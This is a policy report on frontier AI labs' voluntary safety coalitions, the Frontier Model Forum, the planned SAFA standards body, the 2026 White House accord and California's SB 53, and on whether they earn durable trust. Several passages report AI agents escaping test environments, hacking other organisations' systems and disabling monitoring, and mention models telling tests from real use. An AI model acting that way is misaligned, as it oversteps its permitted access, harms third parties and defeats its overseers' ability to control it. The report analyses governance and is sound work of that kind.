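# Industry coalitions for responsible AI led by frontier labs, and whether they build durable trust

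## Voluntary coalitions, binding rules and the meaning of durable trust

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and Meta and xAI compete with them. Since 2023 these rivals have repeatedly made joint promises to develop AI responsibly. They have founded joint organisations and signed joint statements, sometimes with a head of government present, and in 2026 three of them began planning a body to set standards for frontier AI. In this report, "coalition" means any such joint arrangement. Most of the promises have no legal force. Supporters hold that coalitions make companies behave more safely and earn them lasting trust from the public and from governments. Critics answer that coalitions mainly protect the labs' commercial position and help them avoid binding law.

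### Why frontier labs worry people

Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer a medical question or act as an "agent" that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from unreliable answers to loss of human control) and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which rules that come too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Safety testing helps less than one might hope, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release.

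Some of these risks were still largely hypothetical a year ago. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, now describes them as serious and documented. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A month earlier, an OpenAI prototype had broken into an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI did not alert the Australian government until September, and then wrote to a generic inbox that staff check once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). A government in that position relies on the lab to tell it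 about incidents as well as to provide the safeguards.

### Three forms of coalition, and the law

A standing body is a coalition with its own staff, budget and work programme. The main example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Unlike a signed document, it has staff who can keep working between summits and build up expertise.

Companies can make a pledge without forming an organisation, by publishing a list of promises and signing it, with or without a government as host. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the accord") of 29 September 2026 is a one-page pledge from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no enforcement mechanism. Pledges are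 easy to make, and companies have made several in 2026, including one that labs and Indian firms announced in New Delhi in February and the Dumfries House Principles, a British-hosted list that LaCasse reported on in December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

A government that hosts a pledge gives it publicity and some political weight but does not change its legal status. The same is true of government schemes that companies may decline. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked labs to submit their most powerful models for official testing up to 30 days before release, but the order rules out treating this request as a mandatory licence, as KIOS reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

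A self-regulatory organisation has more power over its members because it sets and enforces rules for them. The industry pays for it, and a public regulator often supervises it. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI has no working example yet, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies took FINRA as their model and intend to go ahead without government oversight after a plan for federal involvement stalled. The article also reports that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. Without such powers, SAFA would be a standing body rather than a self-regulatory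 organisation.

A public authority can punish breaches of a binding rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA archive). It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per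 violation.

SB 53 leaves much of the framework's content to the company. In the act's opening findings, legislators noted that the major developers had already begun publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The act therefore attached a penalty to breaking an existing promise. Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify" because the state relies on companies' expertise to design their own risk management but gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

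A binding rule can still be weak. One million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack. The act's definitions may explain why. A "catastrophic" risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone can fall below all of these thresholds. The voluntary accord goes further than SB 53 on external assessment. Its signatories promise to have an independent external auditor assess their controls, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe its approach to using outside assessors.

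Voluntary commitments can also become law. California turned voluntary frameworks into a legal duty, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes the accord as allowing that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Australia has announced that it will legislate, with a new regulator and significant penalties, but the government has not yet published a draft bill, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

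### Timeline

- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum on good practice.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies made safety pledges at the Biden White House.
- 26 July 2023: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
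- 23 January 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave priority to deregulation.
- 29 September 2025: California enacted SB 53.
- 19 February 2026: Labs and Indian firms announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on the date that The Asia Group gives in *The Big Picture*.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.
- 24 September 2026: The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, broke the news of SAFA.
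- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed the accord at the White House.
- 3 December 2026: The accord's signatories and the White House set deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for its first steps.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's belief that a company will keep its promises, while trustworthiness is whether the company does keep them. Either can change without the other. The public may be suspicious of a lab that has kept every promise it made, or widely trust a lab because nobody has checked whether it keeps its promises.

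A company that promptly reports a fault in its own systems has behaved well, but it may lose public confidence that it could have kept for a time by hiding the fault. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI published technical and independent reports, and its spokesperson cited them as evidence of good faith when California sued in November. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used OpenAI's own disclosures in his case, including its report that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and alleged that the company's safety promises were deceptive. A drop in trust after an incident is therefore weak evidence that a company has become less trustworthy, and a lack of public concern may mean only that no one has reported a problem.

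It also matters whose trust is in question. The public knows the labs mainly through products and news reports, and surveys can record its views. Governments show their trust through their actions, which can differ. Within two months of the accord, Trump's administration had accepted a pledge and Trump had praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while California had sued one of the signatories and Australia had promised mandatory safeguards. All three governments were responding to largely the same incidents.

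Aidan Gomez, who heads the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. A competitor can thus expect the labs to keep their safety promises and still distrust their motives.

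Customers and investors care about reliability and about who pays when something goes wrong. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which is franker about risk than company pledges usually are. The labs' own employees see the most, so their confidence deserves particular weight, though it is hard for outsiders to measure. Duball also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. SB 53 now bars developers from retaliating against staff in safety roles who report serious dangers to the authorities.

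### What would make trust durable

The idea of durable trust is useful only if somebody could find that a coalition had failed to earn it, and three tests make such a finding possible.

The first is repeated measurement. Researchers have to ask comparable groups of people the same question on several dates, ideally over years, because a single survey in the week of a signing ceremony may capture little more than reactions to the event. For governments, the equivalent is a record of whether a state keeps relying on voluntary promises or replaces them with law. That record can be ambiguous, since a state may legislate because it has lost confidence in the labs or because it wants to make good practice binding.

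Trust also has to survive bad news, so researchers need to measure it before an incident, soon after it and again much later. Suppose 40 per cent of adults trust the labs to keep their safety promises, but this falls to 30 per cent after a hack and returns to 39 per cent a year later. Trust has almost fully recovered, so it passes this test. It would fail if it stayed at 30 per cent, however well the coalition had done in its first year. Commercial pressure matters too, because a lab that drops a safeguard to keep up with a competitor creates this kind of bad news.

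Durable trust must also survive a change of government. The Biden White House hosted the pledges of July 2023. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) summarizes as putting deregulation and innovation first. A pledge that matters only to the administration that arranged it has won the confidence only of officials who will leave. The accord has not yet faced this test at the federal level and may not before January 2029, when Trump's term ends, so it is too early to say whether it has earned the American government's lasting trust.

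No single kind of evidence can settle whether coalitions build trust of this sort. Polls measure what people believe about the labs, but most respondents have no way to know whether those beliefs are deserved. Researchers produce compliance scores by comparing each promise with what a company has published or done, which measures conduct as far as outsiders can see it, not belief. Even together, polls and scores cannot establish what caused a change, since trust may rise because people like the products, and conduct may improve because a state has threatened a fine. Experiments that show news of a pledge to some people and not to others can isolate its effect on opinion, but usually over minutes rather than years. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027,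 according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meeting these first deadlines would be evidence about the companies' conduct, but researchers would need to measure separately whether any of the companies' audiences trusted them more as a result, and repeat that measurement several times to find out whether the trust lasted.

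## Why rival labs cooperate and when a promise should be believed

Officials reading a lab's safety promise usually cannot tell whether the lab will keep it. Employers face the same difficulty with job applicants, and in *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when employers can learn something useful from a diploma. His theory helps to decide which promises from AI companies to believe, but it does not explain why competitors would make promises together. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for that, some much less flattering to the companies than others.

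### Signals and their costs

In Spence's model, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants would produce work worth 1, and others work worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold, y*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will not study if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1 to deter them. The more productive applicants will study if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, and the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity. When y* is below 1, everyone studies, and the employer cannot use education to distinguish the two groups.

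The result depends on study being a greater burden for one group than for the other. If the burden were equal, both groups would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

A "keeper" here is a lab that will honour a costly safety promise under commercial pressure, and a "breaker" is one that will not. Signing a one-page pledge requires little of either kind at the time, so an observer should expect both to sign and should learn little from a signature. Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a given lab is a keeper. Out of 100 such labs, 40 would be keepers and 60 would be breakers. If 95 per cent of keepers and 90 per cent of breakers sign, the signatories include 38 keepers and 54 breakers, so a signature raises the estimated chance that a lab is a keeper from 40 per cent to only 41 per cent. A refusal is more revealing,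 since 2 keepers and 6 breakers refuse, which lowers the estimate for a lab that stays out to 25 per cent.

An audit can be more informative. Suppose an auditor passes 90 per cent of the 40 keepers and 30 per cent of the 60 breakers. That is 36 keepers and 18 breakers, so a pass raises the estimate that a lab is a keeper to 67 per cent. If a more lenient auditor passes 70 per cent of breakers, 42 breakers pass along with the 36 keepers, and a pass raises the estimate to only 46 per cent. Keepers pass at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes from how many breakers the auditor fails. It is therefore hard for outsiders to judge how much the accord's promise of an external auditor is worth until they know what would make a lab fail.

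*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers show good intentions, defines the "fakeability" of a signal as how easily a company can send it without doing what it stands for. Costs can make faking harder, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted them into four kinds in a 2023 brief on AI. A company "ties its hands" when it makes a public commitment that it would suffer for abandoning. It sinks costs when it spends money at the start, for instance on building testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of a system. Reducible costs are those a company can recover over time, as it might with research that makes models easier to interpret.

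By Spence's standard, a signal must be more expensive for labs that will break their promises than for labs that will keep them. A testing facility that any rich lab can afford may impress visitors without separating careful labs from careless ones. Tied hands are more promising because only a lab that breaks its word is penalized, but someone has to notice the breach and impose the penalty. California's case against OpenAI is an attempt to do this in court. If such suits succeed, publishing a promise will become riskier for labs that break it than for labs that keep it, and readers will have better reason to believe what labs publish.

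Spence's article suggests a more generous view of promises that are easy to make. Its job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Labs make promises repeatedly, so a lab might keep an easy one today in order to be believed later. This works only if the audience finds out whether the lab kept its promise. Spence's employer learns within a reasonable time how productive a new worker is and adjusts the next wage offer, but an official may wait years to learn whether a lab's safeguards work, because severe failures are rare and the lab holds most of the information.

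A signal that perfectly distinguishes safer labs from less safe ones may not make any lab safer. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, compared a world in which education identifies productive people with one in which it makes people productive. In both worlds, employers would see that educated workers produce more. To tell the two apart, they would have to know how the same people would have performed with a different education. Comparing a coalition's members with non-members presents the same problem, since safer labs may be the ones that join.

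### Clubs, shared reputation and free-riding

Labs have a reason to care about one another's conduct. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry, because a bad enough accident would make the public lose trust in every lab and could bring on a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment in the field. The paper still expects labs to have strong incentives to cut corners, because a careless lab's competitors would bear most of the losses.

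Suppose each of six labs can take a precaution that costs it $3 million and, by making an industry-wide scandal less likely, is worth $1 million to every lab, including itself. If all six take it, each gains $6 million and ends up $3 million ahead. A lab that skips it while the other five take it ends up $5 million ahead. Each lab therefore does best by leaving the precaution to the others, which is called free-riding, but if they all do this, nobody gains anything. A penalty of more than $2 million for skipping would remove the temptation if every cheat were caught. If half escape, the penalty has to exceed $4 million.

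A law can supply that penalty and benefit the companies it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies that share the profit from a product. One develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for one use. In some cases, minimum safety requirements make the product safer and both companies better off than they would be without regulation, because the rule commits them to efforts that neither would otherwise make. But if the minimum is low, the developer may cut its own spending on safety, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

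Coalitions have to work without the state's penalties. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) draw on research into voluntary environmental programmes to explain how some succeed. They treat a programme's name as a club good, which is something that many people can use at once but that outsiders can be kept from using, such as a golf course. Members take on costly obligations and in return may advertise their membership, which gives customers, investors and regulators information they could not easily check for themselves.

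A lab expelled from a club loses the use of the club's name but still benefits from the industry's good reputation. In the six-lab example, the threat of expulsion works only if the name alone is worth more than 2 to the lab, perhaps because large customers ask for it or regulators go easier on members. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against members who shirk: external audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. They also take seriously a rival view that professional norms can restrain members without much policing, but they regard whether norms are enough as an empirical question.

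A club's founders must also choose between strict rules and a long list of members, since strict rules put firms off. A larger membership makes the club's name better known, but once every firm belongs, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. Nearly all the leading American labs have signed the accord, so a signature does not help a customer choose between them. The industry still needs wide membership if its main fear is a disaster at the least careful lab. A coalition that tries both to distinguish its members and to guard against such a disaster will do one of these badly.

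Potoski and Prakash warn that after a club has earned respect with strict standards, its sponsors can quietly relax them, because reputations are slow to change. They expect outsiders to be especially suspicious of industry associations on this point, and suggest that sponsors limit their own power to weaken the rules by giving outsiders a vote on them or by requiring large majorities to change them. They also warn that audiences may punish a company for staying out without rewarding it for joining. A coalition could then protect its members from suspicion for years without making anyone trust them more.

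Some evidence suggests that a well-designed club can change its members' conduct. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American industrial facilities subject to clean-air rules, 151 of which had joined ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that relies on outside auditors. After adjusting for each facility's earlier record and the factors that lead facilities to join, they estimated that joining cut the share of months in which a facility was breaking the rules by about 7.7 percentage points, a large effect given the sample average of 11.4 per cent. ISO 14001 seemed to have no way of punishing members who fell short, so they conjectured that its audits and management routines caused the improvement, but they could not test this directly. Other researchers had found no comparable improvement from the chemical industry's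 own programme. The result also depended on government inspectors who recorded violations, and few inspectors do that for AI labs.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes to solve the free-riding problem in AI by making insurance compulsory, preferably through an insurer that the labs own together. No lab could then stay out, and the insurer would set safety practice for the industry. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could grow into such a body but says it has a very long way to go.

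### Forestalling a law

Companies may also cooperate to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this by adapting the theory of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market. In the model, the potential entrant is the public, which has to spend money and effort to get a law passed. If firms restrain themselves enough, the law would add too little to justify the campaign. The paper also found that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. It measured that threat by membership of conservation groups. Self-regulation can therefore produce real improvements even when firms adopt it to forestall a law.

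Whether a voluntary programme benefits the public overall depends on how much legal regulation the public gives up in return. Suppose a law has a 50 per cent chance of passing and would cost firms 100, so their expected cost is 50. A voluntary programme that costs them 10 and cuts the law's chance of passing to 20 per cent lowers their total expected cost to 30 (10 for the programme and 20 for the law). Firms therefore save 20 even if the programme does not improve safety.

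Suppose also that the law would be worth 100 to the public, and that it would replace the programme if it passed. Without the programme, the public's expected benefit is 50. With it, the public has a 20 per cent chance of the law, worth 20, and an 80 per cent chance of having only the programme. The public gains only if 80 per cent of the programme's value is more than 30, so the programme alone must be worth more than 37.5. If it is worth 20, the public's expected benefit falls from 50 to 36 while the firms save money.

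The example assumes that a law would replace the programme. This matches the White House pledges of 2023, which companies said they intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes. The threshold of 37.5 depends heavily on how the programme affects the chance of a law. If the programme cut that chance only from 50 to 45 per cent, it would need to be worth just over 9. If it made a law more likely, the public would gain as long as the programme did some good. SB 53, which grew out of the labs' own frameworks, suggests that a voluntary programme can make a law more likely.

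Maxwell and colleagues are less pessimistic about forestalling than many critics of industry, because they count the cost of political campaigning. Suppose a law is worth 100 to campaigners, who would have to spend 15 to give it a 50 per cent chance of passing. Their expected net gain is 35, so a programme worth 36 to them would leave them better off even if the law then had no chance at all. The paper identifies conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off once such costs are included. The argument is much weaker if campaigners overestimate what the programme achieves. This is a real risk, because *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found in experiments that relatively modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter law.

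Potoski and Prakash find the forestalling account, in which companies set up voluntary programmes to avoid regulation, plausible but incomplete. Campaign groups that often criticise companies have also founded such programmes, in forestry for example, and these groups had no regulation to avoid. A programme that began as a way to avoid regulation may also become more serious over time. Potoski and Prakash would therefore judge a programme by what its members do, whatever its founders wanted.

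### Raising rivals' costs

Some of the cost of meeting a safety standard is the same for a large company as for a small one. An audit programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2 per cent of revenue at a lab that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million. The small lab may have to raise its prices or leave the market. If the large lab then makes $30 million in profit from its rival's former customers, it is $10 million better off after paying for its own audits. Economists call backing a rule for this kind of gain "raising rivals' costs".

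A company that has not signed a pledge is not bound by it, so a purely voluntary coalition can do little to harm rivals outside it. The danger grows if governments later write the coalition's standards into law, or if large buyers insist on membership. Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel makes most sense as a fear of those developments.

Large firms can also have innocent reasons to take the lead. Potoski and Prakash observe that large firms often have the most to lose from an industry's disgrace, and that small firms are wary of programmes whose obligations would cost them more to meet. Big companies writing the rules while small ones object is therefore consistent with both the club theory and the accusation. How the rules treat small firms is a better guide. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, which is the opposite of what a large lab would want if it were using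 safety law to burden start-ups.

### Good faith and the right to make rules

Even if every lab kept a coalition's rules and models became safer as a result, some critics would still object that private companies had no right to decide such matters for everyone else. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives three reasons for governments not to rely on self-regulation. First, market incentives push labs to spend too little on safety. Second, the harm labs cause may fall on others and exceed what the labs could pay. Better audits and compulsory insurance might deal with both problems. Improving the labs' conduct would not answer the third reason, which is that AI will probably transform society, so democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and use it.

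*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) turns this objection into three criteria and applies them to six arrangements, including the labs' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy requires public reasons that the people subject to a decision could reasonably accept. Accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. Non-domination requires that the people affected can challenge and override decisions. Rost rated the commitments "failing" on all three. He grants that labs have invested more in safety than any law required, but argues that good faith does not solve the problem, because the labs define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

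These ratings are Rost's judgement alone, made before the accord. An external auditor would supply some of the missing information, but one hired by the lab cannot give the public a vote or punish the lab for ignoring the findings.

Defenders of coalitions reply that somebody has to act now, and that the labs have the knowledge. This argument has some merit where the technology is changing too fast for legislators. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and judged industry self-regulation the weakest of four settings in which to apply them. Self-regulation had the advantage in getting labs to show outsiders the step-by-step reasoning that models write as they work. Each lab handles this differently, which makes a statute hard to draft, but the labs could agree on a common approach. Self-regulation was no use for methods that need a trusted third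 party to certify what a lab is running, because the labs cannot provide independent certification of themselves. Ansari allows that a consortium with accredited outside auditors might solve this problem.

It is hard to make a governance body independent of the labs, even when outsiders run it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private governance bodies but notes that some of their experts would probably come from the labs and might have a financial stake in them. It suggests requiring staff to sell such holdings, barring people with recent industry experience from the boards, and legally limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

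Expertise and speed can at most justify an interim role for a coalition, and that role needs an end point. The 2023 pledges were nominally meant to last until regulation arrived. But if a coalition's work also makes regulation less likely, as can happen under the forestalling model, the labs could prolong the interim role for as long as they like.

### Observations that would separate the theories

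Forestalling regulation and raising rivals' costs are easy to confuse as reasons for forming a coalition, because both are commercial strategies. But a lab that wants to forestall regulation should resist laws that make its own promises binding, while one that wants to burden its rivals should welcome such laws, provided they apply to everyone.

| Theory | Observations that would support it | Observations that would count against it |
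|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Careless labs avoid strict audits or fail them, and informed observers give more weight to a pass than to a signature | Careful and careless labs sign and pass at similar rates |
| Clubs | Members behave better than they would have outside, gain something that outsiders do not, and lose it if they cheat | A member breaks the rules and loses nothing |
| Forestalling | Labs make pledges when a law looks likely, cite them against the law and lose interest once the threat has passed | Labs strengthen their commitments when no law is in prospect, or support making them binding |
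| Raising rivals' costs | Labs back binding rules with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms | Labs support lighter duties for small firms, and new competitors keep entering the market |

The legitimacy argument is a claim about who ought to rule, so no record of good conduct could refute it. But researchers can look for evidence that people care about having a say as well as about safety. If they do, many of them should still want public regulation after learning that the labs have kept their promises.

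## What the coalitions and pledges require of their members

Potoski and Prakash named audits, disclosure and sanctions as the ways to stop members of a voluntary club from shirking. No coalition of frontier labs now in operation has announced a penalty for members that break their word. The accord's signatories have promised outside audits but have not promised to publish the results. Founding documents can establish facts like these, which the table lists for six arrangements, but other evidence is needed to show whether a company kept its promises.

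| Coalition | Who belongs | Who pays | What members agree to do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Technology companies, charities, universities, news organisations | Companies and foundations | Join working groups and follow guidance if they choose | Nobody | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Members; philanthropists also gave to its research fund | Support joint research and share warnings | Existing members, when a company applies | No published penalty |
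| SAFA (planned) | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are organising it | Undecided | Meet standards on testing, incident reports and audits | Certified auditors, and perhaps SAFA itself | Undecided |
| The accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Each company for itself | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | No penalty in the text; perhaps a lawsuit for deception |
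| Paris call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | No common budget announced | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down | National authorities and outside evaluators, with details unsettled | No penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No signatories; several labs helped with the drafting | No common budget announced | Respect ten broad principles | Nobody | No penalty |

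### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

Five technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and soon brought in charities, academics and news organisations. Its staff and partners write guidance together, for example on labelling AI-generated media and releasing large models, but each company decides for itself whether to follow it. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of its member companies.

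The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum opened membership only to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to work on joint projects. They did not define "strong commitment" in a way outsiders could measure, and existing members decide which companies meet that standard. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole. It also announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, with money from the four founders and several philanthropists. The fund is a weak signal by Spence's standard, because any lab of the founders' size could afford it, but the grants may still pay for useful work. In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. Members have no duty to adopt the reports'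 advice on setting risk thresholds, testing for dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors.

In March 2025, the Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts at misuse, and worrying new capabilities, chiefly those related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A lab that finds a way to get its own model to help with a biological weapon can warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Companies outside the agreement have no right to these warnings, and an expelled member would lose them. That makes the warnings a club good in Potoski and Prakash's sense, and probably the most valuable thing the Forum could take away from a member.

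Members have a good reason to keep the warnings confidential, because a published method for bypassing a safeguard would help attackers. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from knowing how many warnings the labs have exchanged, how quickly they sent them or whether the recipients fixed anything. A yearly count of warnings sent and flaws repaired would reveal little to an attacker and would let outsiders see whether members use the agreement.

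### SAFA and the dispute over testing

Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning a second body that would do more than share information and publish advice. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that founding such organisations solves the problem of governing AI, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the fullest retelling of The Information's story. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public worry about a risk.

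The plan began publicly with a proposal by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, on 14 July 2026. He called for an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency, as reported in 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He was open to either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies turned to a self-regulatory organisation after a draft executive order on a public-private partnership stalled.

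FINRA's power comes partly from American law, which requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also review FINRA's rules and decisions. SAFA would begin with neither compulsory membership nor a public supervisor. A lab that it expelled could keep selling the same models unless customers or a government acted on the expulsion.

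SAFA's planned functions are more concrete than anything in the Forum's remit. It would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the labs' earlier promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. A common reporting rule could correct an obvious weakness by specifying how quickly a lab must warn a victim and whom it must contact. Under such a rule, OpenAI's late message to a generic Australian government inbox would have been a breach as well as poor judgement.

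The working group has not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but ETV Bharat reports concern within the industry that it lacks the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models. 李 adds that some members of the group want SAFA to supplement CAISI's tests, though nobody has settled how the two would divide the work. An additional well-funded tester could find dangers that CAISI misses. But a body created by the labs would then write the standards, test models against them and certify anyone else allowed to check the results. Outsiders would struggle to discover its errors, particularly if companies began to treat SAFA tests as a substitute for government ones.

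Membership is equally unsettled. SAFA's founders would have a large say in whom it covers, because SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. 李 reports that the planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, which others can download and run. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has opposed industry-wide coordination on safety and prefers each company to take responsibility for its own products. Some people in the industry fear that open-model developers will have little part in writing rules that may later apply to them.

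The planners have considered people with ties to both political parties, which could help SAFA outlast a change of government. The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Another candidate is Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who leads the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano's board seat illustrates how hard it is to find experts with no connection to the labs they would judge. Not everyone under consideration had heard from the group when The Information published its story.

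SAFA does not appear to have launched. Some news aggregators reported a formal launch in October, but the better-sourced accounts describe only a plan. Stan reported in late September that the aim was to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without a charter, nobody can yet say what members would have to do or what they would lose by breaking the rules.

### The White House accord

The accord asks for something simpler, which each company can do without a new institution. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They first accepted that each lab is responsible for the safety of its own technology and should develop it "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump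 and Industry Leaders* (2026).

They then agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
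- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause on hacking was a response to recent incidents, including OpenAI's. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed a testing incident too.

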